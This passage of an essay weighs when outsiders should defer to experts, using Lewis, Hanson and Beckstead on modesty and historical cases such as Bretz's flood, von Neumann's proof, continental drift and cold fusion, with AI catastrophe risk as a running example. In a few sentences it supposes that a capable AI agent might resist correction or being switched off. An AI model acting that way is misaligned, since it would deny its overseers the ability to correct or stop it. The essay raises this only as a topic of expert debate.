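Deference inside a field adds to the problem. Lewis gives an example in which Adam puts the chance of something at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%, but Beatrice defers halfway and reports 60%. Charlie, who would have said 40%, averages the two reports with his own view and gets 60%. The average of the three original opinions is about 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis therefore wants people to keep two numbers, the one they would reach on their own and the one they hold after considering others' views, and to publish the first. Few experts say which they are reporting. In Econlib's *how confident should you be*, the economist Scott Sumner admits that when he calls for abolishing the agency that insures American bank deposits, he should strictly give the consensus some probability of being right. He leaves this out because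 he assumes that intelligent readers make the adjustment themselves.

### Lewis's question to the critic

None of this shows that the outsider knows better. Lewis's argument for modesty starts with two equally able people who have shared all their reasons and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident and the other person is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favour either, and so should say 60%. Adam and the other person know as much about their own reliability as the onlooker does, so they should also say 60%. If Adam moves back towards 80% because his reasons still seem good to him, he counts them twice, since they already produced his 80%. By the same argument, a layperson who disagrees with a more reliable expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view.

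Lewis asks anyone who finds a flaw in the experts, "How are you better?" A poor forecasting record removes one of the experts' advantages, but they may still know far more facts. The amateur may be just as politically biased. Even a fault that only the experts have may leave them ahead. A drug company wants good trial results, for example, but those are easier to get if the drug works. If the professionals are hopeless, some other group becomes the expert class, perhaps intelligent people outside universities who have thought about the subject for years. They may not share the critic's confidence either.

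In *Why Be Contrarian?*, the economist Robin Hanson made a similar point against a book by Yudkowsky about how institutions fail. He argued that broken institutions do not by themselves explain why Yudkowsky's readers should expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. Someone who established in 2014 that machine-learning researchers had never studied AI catastrophe would have faced the same difficulty. The researchers' rejection of the risk would have lost most of its weight, but the critic would have been no better at judging premises about software.

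Lewis also replies to people who think they have a decisive argument. A student on an introductory economics course learns that a minimum wage makes employers dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum, then finds that economists are divided on the policy. The economists all took the introductory course, so they presumably know something the student doesn't. This reasoning is strong when the experts have heard the argument but fails when their opinion is only a default attitude, so Lewis needs a different rule for neglected arguments.

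### Forecasting what the experts would think

His rule is that the right credence in such a case is a suitably discounted forecast of what the experts would believe if they knew the argument. Suppose the experts now put a claim at 2%, and an outsider who knows a neglected argument for it would privately put it at 60%. The outsider thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the argument would move the experts to 30%, and otherwise expects them to stay at 2%. The forecast is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%, so the outsider's credence should be 9%, and the private 60% isn't used in the calculation.

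Lewis adds the discount because people overrate their own discoveries. The experts may already know the argument and not discuss it because it is weak, or someone may have answered it in a paper the outsider never found. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had proposed a similar rule in *Common sense as a prior*, which was to believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose them by signs of trustworthiness that most people accept, such as success in science or business, because people often share blind spots with those who impress them personally.

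The rule works well for the wartime explosives. An outsider in the early 1940s who somehow understood nuclear fission could have considered what the chemists would say after a physicist explained it to them. They would probably have granted that the energy was there and left the engineering to others. This forecast gives the right answer, whereas a poll of the chemists would have given the wrong one. But the forecast was easy to make because fission was supported by measurements that any chemist would have respected.

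Predicting how experts would respond is much harder when the case is an argument about machines that nobody has built, and nobody has yet shown the experts the argument. In 2014, one reader of Bostrom might have found him convincing and expected most machine-learning researchers to agree, while another might have found a flaw in the second chapter and expected them to notice it. Each forecast is mostly a copy of the forecaster's own opinion, which the rule was meant to exclude. The rule is still better than none, because the two readers now disagree about something observable, and they could settle it with a bet on how an expert shown the argument would respond. Until somebody runs that test, the best anchor is probably how often experts have changed their minds about other neglected arguments of similar quality, and that rate is low enough to lower both forecasts.

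It is also unclear which reaction to forecast. Experts who despise a subject might laugh at a good argument about it as readily as at a bad one, and then their actual reaction would be no better evidence than their default attitude. Beckstead addresses this in principle by requiring that people be trying to have accurate views, and he concedes that his approach is weakest where people are unwilling to weigh arguments carefully. But nobody can observe how the experts would have reacted if they had been more patient.

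A favourable reaction can also mislead. Beckstead imagines the world's smartest creationist debating a high-school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly, but Beckstead thinks the student should hardly update, because equally capable people could have beaten the student from the other side. An expert who hears a skilled advocate on an unfamiliar subject is in a somewhat similar position. A fair test would include the best available replies and give the expert time to think of others.

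### Using the arguments to choose the experts

Another reply to Lewis is that outsiders should defer, but somebody has to decide to whom. Suppose a person wants to know whether sleeping pills work. Under modesty, she may leave out a doctor who believes in homeopathy, since that belief shows poor judgement about medicine. It would be odd if she had to keep a doctor whose homeopathic reasoning came to light only when he talked about sleeping pills. If bad reasoning about medicine in general counts against an adviser, bad reasoning about the question she is asking should count too.

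This permission is easy to abuse. Someone who thinks that imports make a country poor could use it to dismiss every trade economist for reasoning badly about trade. In their 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka both accepted that choosing experts is difficult, and Lewis warned that a person can adjust the weights until the chosen experts give the answer that person already wanted.

Using the arguments to work out what a question is about is safer than using them to mark down experts for their conclusions. Lewis himself suggests a compromise along these lines, in which outsiders judge for themselves which considerations bear on a question, then defer to the people who know about each one on how much weight it deserves. His example is astronomers who thought space travel impossible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but they were not experts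 on whether an engine could produce it. On AI catastrophe, outsiders would ask machine-learning researchers how training shapes a system's behaviour, but would not rely on them for whether an agent with an arbitrary goal would resist correction, unless those researchers had studied that too.

### When a quick dismissal is worth something

There is also a good deal to say for the default attitude, since most of the strange claims that reach experts are wrong. In *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blogger describes taking such claims seriously. He gave significant credence to Hanson's view that health care does little for health, until he read a long post explaining why it was wrong. After several such experiences, he became much less sympathetic to contrarians. An expert who dismissed the same claims in ten seconds would have saved a lot of time.

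But a dismissal can be sensible for the expert and still tell an outsider nothing. A professor who throws away every letter from a stranger may be managing his time perfectly, and the letter in the bin is no likelier to be wrong than it was in the envelope. The outsider who started the claim at 10% presumably did so because most claims of that kind fail. If the expert dismisses it for the same reason, the outsider must not lower the number again. How much a dismissal adds depends on whether the expert reacted to some feature that true claims rarely have. With invented figures:

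| How the expert comes to reject claims | Rejects if true | Rejects if false | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them all away unread | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Finds them strange | 85% | 95% | 9% |
| Looks briefly for the usual signs of a crank | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Studies the arguments | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Sees a conflict with a well-tested result | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |

The bottom row shows that a dismissal made in seconds can deserve more weight than a week's study. Lewis told Habryka about someone who claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, and offered his notebook for inspection. Lewis thought it safe to decline. Kurt Gödel proved in 1940 that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot disprove the hypothesis unless those axioms are inconsistent, so a disproof from them almost certainly contains a mistake. Earlier work by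 people who did consider the question justifies the quick answer.

Habryka contrasted this with someone who spends some time on Google and concludes, against the view of the intelligence services, that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction. If he did not know the person well, he would have given them at most a 20% or 30% chance of being right. He allowed that much, which is far more than the disproof deserves, because he had never heard of a large class of experts who reliably got such questions right. Lewis would have given the searcher's opinion almost no weight, since thousands of people hold opinions on both sides and experts have spent a great deal of time on the matter. The searcher would have been right about Iraq, but one case proves little about the policy.

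The other reason to give default attitudes some weight is general skill, since clever people with good habits of thought do better than chance on subjects they have never studied. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, often beat specialists on world politics after some reading. Habryka would have been torn between asking an ordinary physicist whether cold fusion is possible and asking a superforecaster with a week to look into it. Lewis agreed that some skills transfer, but thought they transfer less far than Habryka did, since a strong chess player isn't necessarily strong at Go. He also remarked that most physicists don't work on cold fusion and would just find it weird, and in saying so he conceded that their opinion would be a default attitude.

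People can also be right for reasons they cannot give. Beckstead retells a story about villagers in Java who treated children's night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting doctors could not see how this would work until they noticed that the villagers then fed the child the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. An engineer's feeling that a machine would never behave as some philosopher describes might reflect the same sort of knowledge. But people build up such knowledge by seeing results, as the villagers could when they checked whether a child's sight had improved, and nobody had any feedback on machines more capable than people.

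An expert's quick dismissal of a claim deserves real weight if the expert can name an established result that the claim would violate, or if the claim closely resembles many others that the expert has seen proved right or wrong. It deserves little if the claim concerns a situation outside everyone's experience, or if judging it takes skills that belong partly to another field. A machine-learning researcher who in 2014 dismissed a claim that some program had become conscious had good reason to, having seen many programs and many such claims. Dismissing the claim that a far more capable successor might resist being switched off seems closer to the second case. The researcher's knowledge still bore on part of that claim, such as whether systems of that kind would have goals in the relevant sense, and a dismissal based on that part would deserve more weight than one given without reasons.

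### The excuse that is open to every crank

Believers in astrology, perpetual motion and miracle cures can all say that the experts never looked. Hanson called this excuse "Few Who Study Us Disagree" and listed it among several in *Contrarian Excuses*, a post he wrote after an argument with Yudkowsky. He explained that it always seems to work because critics have less patience than advocates for studying what the advocates write, so most people who have studied it are advocates. If a few critics read everything and reject it, the advocates can write more and complain that the critics haven't read that. If the critics persist, the advocates can object that they know too little mathematics or sociology.

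People make the excuse whether their claims are true or false, so hearing it is hardly evidence of anything. Hanson holds that neutral outsiders should start out thinking a contrarian view less likely than the standard one, though perhaps likely enough to deserve investigation. He says contrarians who want more credence should point to strong outside indicators that correlate with being right. When Beckstead applied his own rule to religion, he argued that believers seldom try hard to be accurate about God, but admitted that his reasons felt "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses".

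The excuse that experts never examined a claim can be true, but its defender needs evidence that a crank would find hard to supply. The experts might misstate the argument, for example, or be unable to name anyone who has answered it. Their disagreement alone does not show that they did not look. The defender should also give a reason for the neglect that would have applied even if the claim were good, such as wartime secrecy or a question that falls between two departments. Saying that the experts are afraid of the truth is not enough, because anyone can say it.

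All of that only returns the claim to where it stood before the experts rejected it. To make it more likely than that, the contrarian needs evidence for the claim itself, and the reactions of capable people with no prior interest in it can supply some. These people have to come from outside the movement, since those who sought out the argument were probably half convinced already. It also helps if the contrarian says beforehand who would be a fair judge and what reply would count as an answer. The situation Hanson describes, in which critics can never have read enough, can arise only when nobody has set the standard in advance.

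Even then, a good record of dissent justifies less confidence than the people who have one tend to think. Lewis compares people with a reputation for being correct contrarians to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict, but still fail more often than they succeed. He thinks that when such a person attacks a consensus, an outsider should become less confident in it without adopting the contrarian's view. The contrarian may find the matter worth investigating further, but should rely on the consensus until that work succeeds.

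## Historical cases of scientists dismissing what they had not studied

Contrarians who admit that most dissent fails still tend to cite cases in which scientists dismissed an idea that turned out to be true. These cases are the main evidence people offer that a whole field can be confidently wrong about a question nobody in it has studied. Showing that the scientists were wrong is not enough to support that claim. It also matters what they had examined before they dismissed the idea, what changed their minds, and how long that took, and popular accounts are often unreliable on these points.

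### The flood that carved eastern Washington

The Channeled Scabland of eastern Washington State is a region of dry canyons and former waterfalls cut into black basalt, with huge mounds of gravel high above the valley floors. J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, took students there for eight summers from 1922. In 1923 he proposed that one enormous flood from the edge of an ice-age glacier had formed the whole landscape in a short time. He traced the flood downstream as far as Portland, and a colleague calculated that nearly two million cubic metres of water a second had passed through one gap in the hills.

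Geologists disliked this kind of explanation on principle. Their science had developed by replacing biblical catastrophes with slow processes still observable today, and many took this doctrine, uniformitarianism, to mean that nothing much larger or faster had ever happened. On 12 January 1927 Bretz defended his flood in Washington, D.C., where several members of the US Geological Survey had come with prepared replies. *Meeting 423*, an entry in the Geological Society of Washington's database, puts the attendance at 37. Some contemporaries called the evening "a lynching", according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)*.

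*The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008), the fullest history of the dispute, shows that at least three of the critics had studied the region. Oscar Meinzer had published on its geology and groundwater in 1918, Edwin McKnight had mapped part of it in 1921 and 1922, and Joseph Pardee, who made one minor comment, had worked there in 1922. W. C. Alden, who led the attack and ran the Survey's ice-age geology, had never visited. It is less clear whether the other two speakers, James Gilluly and G. R. Mansfield, had been there. This history contradicts the usual account, in which the critics had never seen the ground. Glaciers.us, an educational website, gives a version of that account, stating that only one of the critics whose responses appeared in print had been to the area.

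The critics who knew the area had real arguments against Bretz's premises. McKnight (1927), in *The Spokane Flood*, discussed three dry valleys that end high in the bluffs above the Columbia River instead of running down to it. Bretz thought the floodwater had stood at that height when the valleys emptied into it. McKnight thought the river had once run about three miles further west and had since eroded eastward, removing the lower ends of the valleys. As evidence he pointed to a nearby valley that also ends above the river, but was cut by local rainwater and must have taken far longer to form than any flood lasted. McKnight also counted it as an advantage that his account had "no catastrophic element", but geologists' dislike of catastrophes was not evidence against a flood.

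Gilluly correctly calculated that neither of Bretz's suggested sources, a sudden warm spell or a volcano erupting under the ice, could have supplied the water. In a recent review, *The Missoula and Bonneville floods*, O'Connor, Baker and colleagues (2020), geologists who work on the floods, accept that the missing source was a valid objection but call the objections to the flood's size "dogmatic rather than scientific". That seems a fair description of Alden's objections but rather harsh on McKnight, who argued from the profiles of particular valleys.

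Richard Foster Flint of Yale, a later critic of Bretz's flood theory, had studied the region more closely than the other critics. He spent four field seasons there and in 1938 published a detailed case that "leisurely streams with normal discharge" had eroded it. He had seen Bretz's gravel bars and agreed about their shape, but thought they were the worn remains of river terraces. He also argued that similar scabland lay along the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had ever proposed an unusual flood. In 1968 another geologist showed that an unusual flood had scoured that stretch of the Snake too. Flint may have had personal motives, since Bretz had sat on his doctoral committee and voted to fail him, but Flint had studied the question. Other critics had studied it less. Charles Keyes relied on a cursory look at maps, and E. T. Hodge published his glacial theory only in outline, with no detailed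 reference to the terrain.

The water had come from Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in Montana held back by a dam of ice. Pardee had described the lake in 1910 and suggested it to Bretz as the source in 1925, but Bretz took about three years to accept the idea. Pardee said nothing about it in public. His supervisor, Alden, had written in 1922 that Pardee's findings in the scablands "warn against premature publication". At a meeting in Seattle in 1940, Pardee finally presented evidence that the lake had emptied suddenly, including ripples of coarse gravel up to 15 metres high on its old floor. Even then he did not say where the water went. His listeners worked it out, and on the excursion that followed, which Flint led, they countered Flint's explanations stop by stop. Pardee retired in 1941 and submitted the full paper a few months later, so Alden never had to review it.

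The lake's volume was consistent with the estimated flow. It held about 2,000 cubic kilometres, which would have drained in under two weeks at the rate Bretz's colleague had estimated, some 160 cubic kilometres a day. Bretz went back in 1952 with a colleague whose job was to doubt every identification. New maps and aerial photographs showed giant ripples on the surfaces that Flint had called terraces, and by the 1960s, about forty years after Bretz proposed the flood, most geologists accepted it. Bretz had been wrong about the number of floods, however. O'Connor and colleagues report evidence of dozens, probably more than a hundred.

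So only some of the scepticism rested on default attitudes. The sceptics' clearest weakness was that they were not independent of one another. They shared a doctrine, and most had the same employer. The man who knew where the water came from also worked for the person least willing to hear about it.

### Astronomers on spaceflight

Early dismissals of space travel often rested on calculations that the critics had not thought through. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemist, pointed out that an object needs about 15,000 calories of energy per gram to escape the Earth, whereas nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could think of, yields less than 1,500. He concluded that even an explosive with nothing to carry could not leave the planet. Both figures are about right, but a rocket burns its fuel and expels it along the way, so the fuel does not have to escape the Earth.

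The correct sum was already in print. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published it in 1903. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed *u*, and its mass falls from *M* to *m* as the fuel burns, it gains a speed of

*v* = *u* × ln(*M*/*m*).

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second needs an *M*/*m* of about 42 to reach the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres a second. So, ignoring air resistance and the fuel spent fighting gravity, a 42-tonne rocket could send one tonne away from the Earth. Building one would be difficult but physically possible.

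Some astronomers dismissed travel to the moon without making any calculation. In 1927 a popular magazine reported William H. Pickering's opinion that a telescope was the only feasible way of getting there. Others calculated from bad assumptions. J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, worked out in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at launch to bring one pound back from the moon. Arthur C. Clarke, who collected such errors in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), thought this too high by a factor of about a million. Because Campbell had examined the question, a reader in 1941 who looked only for signs of study would have trusted him over the enthusiasts for space travel.

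Richard Woolley is the most famous of the sceptics and the one who least deserves his reputation. When he arrived in London around the start of 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he told reporters at the airport that the prospect of interplanetary travel was "utter bilge". TIME's *Utter Bilge?* reported that same month that he said this because he did not think anybody would ever put up enough money. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* quotes the rest of the remark, in which Woolley added that the same sum spent on astronomical equipment would teach people much more about the universe. People often misreport the remark as a prediction, made weeks before the first satellite went up, that physics forbade spaceflight.

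Dworetsky, an astronomer at University College London, corrected the legend about Woolley in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. He dated the remark to 1956, not 1957, and quoted Woolley as saying that a trip to the moon would cost as much as a major war. Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites. Dworetsky thought Woolley's one failure was not foreseeing that a great power would pay for the trip to raise its prestige. Woolley's estimate was good, since the Apollo programme cost roughly 25 billion dollars, not far below what the United States had spent on the Korean War.

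Woolley knew a great deal about astronomy and a fair amount about rockets, but his verdict depended on how governments would behave in a cold war, which he knew no more about than anyone else. Readers still took it as an astronomer's ruling. The *Spectator* columnist Pharos (1956) wanted to give him a medal, and wished he had told the space enthusiasts to take up model yachting instead. The first satellite flew in October 1957, and people landed on the moon within fourteen years of the interview. The Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism*, written by a later acquaintance of Woolley's, reports that he replied "It depends what you mean by utter bilge" when asked about the remark after the first satellite launch.

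### A proof that hardly anyone checked

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the chances of different results. From the beginning, some physicists suspected that further facts, which they called hidden variables, fix each result in advance, and that the theory leaves them out. In 1932 John von Neumann, one of the best mathematicians alive, published what looked like a proof that this was impossible. For three decades physicists cited it to dismiss the idea. Max Born did so in lectures he published in 1949, where John Bell, a young physicist from Belfast, first read of von Neumann's argument.

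The weak step can be shown with a little arithmetic. Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let *X* be the spin along one direction, *Y* the spin at right angles to it, and *S* the sum *X* + *Y*. Quantum mechanics treats *S* as √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring *S* gives about +1.41 or −1.41. Over many electrons in the same state, the average of *S* exactly equals the average of *X* plus the average of *Y*.

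Von Neumann required the same rule to hold for any state that hidden variables could describe. In such a state every quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so under the rule ±1.41 would have to equal ±1 ± 1. The right-hand side can only be −2, 0 or 2, so he concluded that no such states exist.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, saw the problem by 1935. The rule is true of quantum averages, but nothing requires it to be true of each electron. Measuring *X*, *Y* and *S* takes three different arrangements of the apparatus, and no experimenter can use all three on the same electron at once. By requiring the individual values to add up, von Neumann had assumed most of what he meant to prove. Hermann published this in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and it had almost no effect.

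In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory that gave the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Von Neumann's proof was supposed to rule out such theories, and Bell later wrote that he "saw the impossible done". But Bell read no German, and von Neumann's book did not appear in English until 1955. When he finally studied the proof, he found the same gap Hermann had found. The journal mislaid his paper, which did not come out until 1966, 34 years after von Neumann's book and 31 years after Hermann's answer. Bell's study of Bohm's theory also led him to the theorem that now carries his name, and experiments on that theorem won a Nobel Prize in 2022, so the neglect probably delayed important physics.

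In an interview towards the end of his life, Bell called the proof silly. Some philosophers now think he was unfair. In *Von Neumann's "No Hidden Variables" Proof* (2010), Jeffrey Bub argued that von Neumann had never claimed to exclude every hidden-variable theory. Bub reads the proof as showing that no such theory can represent physical quantities the way quantum mechanics does, and Bohm's theory does represent them differently. N. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in *Homer nodded* (2018) that Hermann and Bell had understood von Neumann well enough and that the gap in his proof is real.

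The dispute matters for von Neumann's reputation but matters little in judging the physicists who relied on him. They cited either a sound theorem for something it did not say, as Bub holds, or a faulty one, as Mermin and Schack hold. Either way, they could have found the mistake by reading a few pages. Von Neumann's reputation discouraged them from doing so. They had another reason to leave hidden variables alone, since the existing theory worked and Bohm's predicted nothing new, but that did not justify calling the idea impossible.

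### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read the next day's newspaper report, was annoyed by it, and soon afterwards had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The discovery of fission and the atomic bomb followed within twelve years. Stuart Russell and others have retold the story as a warning about AI.

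Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power is a poor example of dismissal without study. He knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, and his reasoning was sound for every process then known. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each hit released dozens of times the energy of the proton that caused it, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford turned out to be wrong because of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off the next, and which nobody had yet discovered.

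Historians also disagree about whether Rutherford believed his "moonshine" remark. John Jenkin, in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), notes that around 1930 Rutherford privately advised Maurice Hankey, secretary of the government's defence committee, to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter to the country's defence. Jenkin thinks the public remark hid a private worry. A simpler reading is that Rutherford was deflating newspaper excitement about the method he was working with and had a more open mind about the distant future. People do talk differently to reporters and officials, but a private warning that something might matter is weak evidence that he expected it to.

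Szilard went to see Rutherford in 1934 and, by his own account, got nowhere. He had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but did not yet know of a material that would sustain one. A sceptic who heard him out and rejected the idea had considered the argument, and had a fair reply given the evidence in 1934.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and since drifted apart. He cited the match between the coasts of Africa and South America and the similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, and popular accounts sometimes portray them as unwilling to listen to an outsider.

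Scientists did consider Wegener's theory of continental drift. Petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in New York in 1926, and specialists went through his evidence piece by piece. Charles Schuchert moved shapes of modelling clay over a globe and reported that the coasts did not fit well. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. Wegener had also used measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimetres.

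Harold Jeffreys was right that the forces Alfred Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, and other critics were right to doubt his measurements of Greenland's drift. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but most geologists remained unconvinced. Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the missing mechanism was therefore not the real obstacle, at least in America. Geologists have accepted other things, such as ice ages, without an agreed cause. On her account, drift clashed with American geologists' views of how to do good science and with their explanation of the balance of the crust. Geologists in South Africa, who worked among rocks that matched those in South America, were more receptive.

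New observations settled the question of continental drift. In the 1950s the magnetism preserved in old rocks indicated that continents had moved relative to the poles and to one another. In the 1960s ship surveys found symmetrical stripes of alternating magnetism on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor were forming there and spreading outward. In 1965 a computer fit the Atlantic coasts together very closely along the edge of the continental shelf. Within about three years most geophysicists had changed their minds, some fifty-five years after Wegener's first lecture.

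The rejection of continental drift was, by almost any test, a considered verdict. Its critics had engaged with the arguments and answered several of them correctly. But from the weakness of the evidence for drift, they wrongly concluded that the continents did not move, when they had no strong evidence that the continents stood still.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two respected electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode and measured more heat than the current supplied. If they had been right, this would have been one of the most valuable discoveries ever made.

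Physicists had an immediate reason for doubt. When two nuclei of heavy hydrogen fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. One watt of heat from that reaction comes with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, which would have been very dangerous to anyone standing beside the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons had survived their experiments and reported only a tiny fraction of that number. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process was producing the heat.

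Many physicists dismissed cold fusion without testing it, but laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks, and some of the researchers hoped it would work. By early May 1989, a group from the California Institute of Technology had reported failure and explained how errors in measuring heat could look like excess heat. The British nuclear laboratory at Harwell, which had Fleischmann's advice, also found nothing. In November, a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. A team funded by Google later tried again over several years and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

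A small community still believes in cold fusion and says that mainstream physicists never gave it a fair hearing. An outsider can check this complaint, because the negative tests were published with descriptions of how they were done. Most physicists who dismiss cold fusion today have never read those papers, but they are relying on people who tested it.

### The ulcer bacterium

The discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers is probably the most often told story of experts overlooking the truth. But the long agreement that acid was to blame began with a 1954 study in which Palmer looked for bacteria in specimens from more than a thousand stomachs. He apparently missed them because he used a stain that shows them poorly.

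The usual story about Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that a bacterium causes ulcers, is mostly legend. In it, the medical profession mocked them until Marshall, in desperation, drank a culture of the bacterium and gave himself an ulcer. He did drink it, in 1984, but he got an inflamed stomach and no ulcer, so the experiment could not have settled the argument about ulcers. Kimball Atwood, a physician, reviewed the published record in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) and found that researchers took up the idea quickly. Marshall and Warren described the bacterium in *The Lancet* in 1983, and within a couple of years laboratories in several countries had found it too.

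An Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's submission for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. But specialists who were slow to accept that the bacterium caused ulcers had decent grounds. Most people who carry it never develop an ulcer, and finding it in ulcer patients did not show that it caused their ulcers, because it might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. The obvious test was to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers returned. Marshall's group published such a trial in 1988, other groups confirmed that ulcers came back far less often after the bacteria were killed, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

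Eleven years from the first reports to official advice is not slow for medicine, because each trial had to follow patients for a year or more. Ordinary doctors took longer to change their prescriptions.

### Why the stories cannot give a rate

A list of cases can't show how often scientists are wrong when they dismiss something they have not studied, because nobody counted the dismissals. Fifty mistaken dismissals in a century would be alarming if scientists had dismissed a hundred ideas in that time, but reassuring if they had dismissed a hundred thousand.

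Historical cases overrepresent mistaken dismissals, because people write the history of an ignored idea when it turns out to be true and rarely when it turns out to be false. The scientist who was ignored may get a medal, as Bretz did at the age of 97. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining proposals for squaring the circle, doubling the cube, trisecting an angle or building a perpetual-motion machine. It must have rejected a great many proposals unread after that. Mathematicians proved in the following century that the three geometrical problems cannot be solved with ruler and compass, and nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine. Hardly anybody cites this as an example of expert judgement, although it probably involved more dismissals than all the famous errors put together.

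The same academy also made a famous error about something it had examined. A few years before the academy correctly rejected perpetual-motion machines without examining them, a committee that included the chemist Lavoisier studied a meteorite that villagers had seen fall at Lucé and reported that it had not come from the sky.

The cases that are remembered get distorted in retelling. Glaciers.us understates how many critics visited the scablands, the Woolley legend turns a remark about money into one about physics, and the Marshall legend adds an ulcer and leaves out several years of cooperative research. Each change makes the experts seem to have examined less than they did, as one would expect if people pass on the version with the better moral. The stories therefore exaggerate how far experts dismissed ideas without studying them, even when the experts were wrong.

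Some true ideas must have been dismissed by everyone and never revived, and no list of cases can include them. Hermann's criticism was nearly one of them. If Bell had not found the mistake himself, historians might never have looked for her. The true rate at which dismissed ideas prove right could therefore be higher than these stories suggest, but it seems much more likely to be lower because there are so many bad ideas.

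### Counting the practices that failed

Medicine offers better evidence, because its researchers regularly test what the profession already believes and publish the results. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 tested a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors were already using.

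Of the 363 tests, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, meaning that it did no better than a simpler or older alternative, or did worse. Another 138 (38%) upheld it, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

Surgeons commonly washed out and smoothed arthritic knees through small incisions, and patients reported feeling better afterwards. In 2002 a group in Houston published a trial in which some patients unknowingly received only the incisions, and they did as well as those who had the full operation. The surgeons who had performed the operation for years were experts on knees and had seen its results themselves, but they had no comparison group.

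Prasad and colleagues counted the tests whichever way they came out, so their figure has a proper denominator. That doesn't mean 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers choose which treatments to test. A trial costs millions, and its organisers need to persuade an ethics committee that the answer is uncertain, so they pick treatments that somebody already doubts. They do not assign patients at random to go without insulin or without a cast on a broken leg. The journal's editors also choose which trials to publish, and they probably find a trial that overturns a common treatment more interesting than one that confirms it.

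A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of which practices to test can matter. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. If researchers test half of the useless ones and only 5% of the sound ones, they run 50 trials of useless practices and 45 of sound ones. About 53% of the trials end in a reversal, close to what Prasad and colleagues found among the clear results, though only 10% of the practices are useless. With different guesses about how researchers choose, the same finding would fit 5% or 30% of practices being useless.

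The study also counts practices that experts had accepted, whereas the cases of Bretz and Wegener concern ideas that experts had rejected. Someone could be too quick to adopt treatments and still be an excellent judge of which strange claims to ignore. The study supports the narrower claim that practices professionals had agreed on without a good test often failed one, at least where somebody had a reason to be suspicious, even when the professionals had years of daily experience with them.

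Measuring how often experts wrongly dismiss work requires starting from the work they dismissed. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, did this on a small scale. It followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Papers that editors rejected without review went on to receive fewer citations than papers rejected after review, so the editors' quick judgements had some predictive value. But the three journals had also rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review. Citations measure attention, and a widely cited paper can be wrong. Still, the results fit what one would expect of quick dismissals in general, that they are right on average about ordinary work and least reliable about the few submissions that matter most.

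## What machine-learning researchers published against AI risk before 2023

Machine-learning researchers mostly gave their opinions of AI catastrophe in unrecorded conversations, but some of the best-known published their objections. An outsider can check these objections against four questions. Does the author name the argument for catastrophe, or only a film or a newspaper scare? Would people who believe the argument accept the author's statement of it? Does the author say which premise is wrong, and why? Does the author address replies the other side had already published?

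An author who states the argument fairly and responds to one of its premises shows that they have engaged with it. Responding to the published replies as well is a higher standard, and few scientists writing for a newspaper meet it on any subject.

### Too far off to work on

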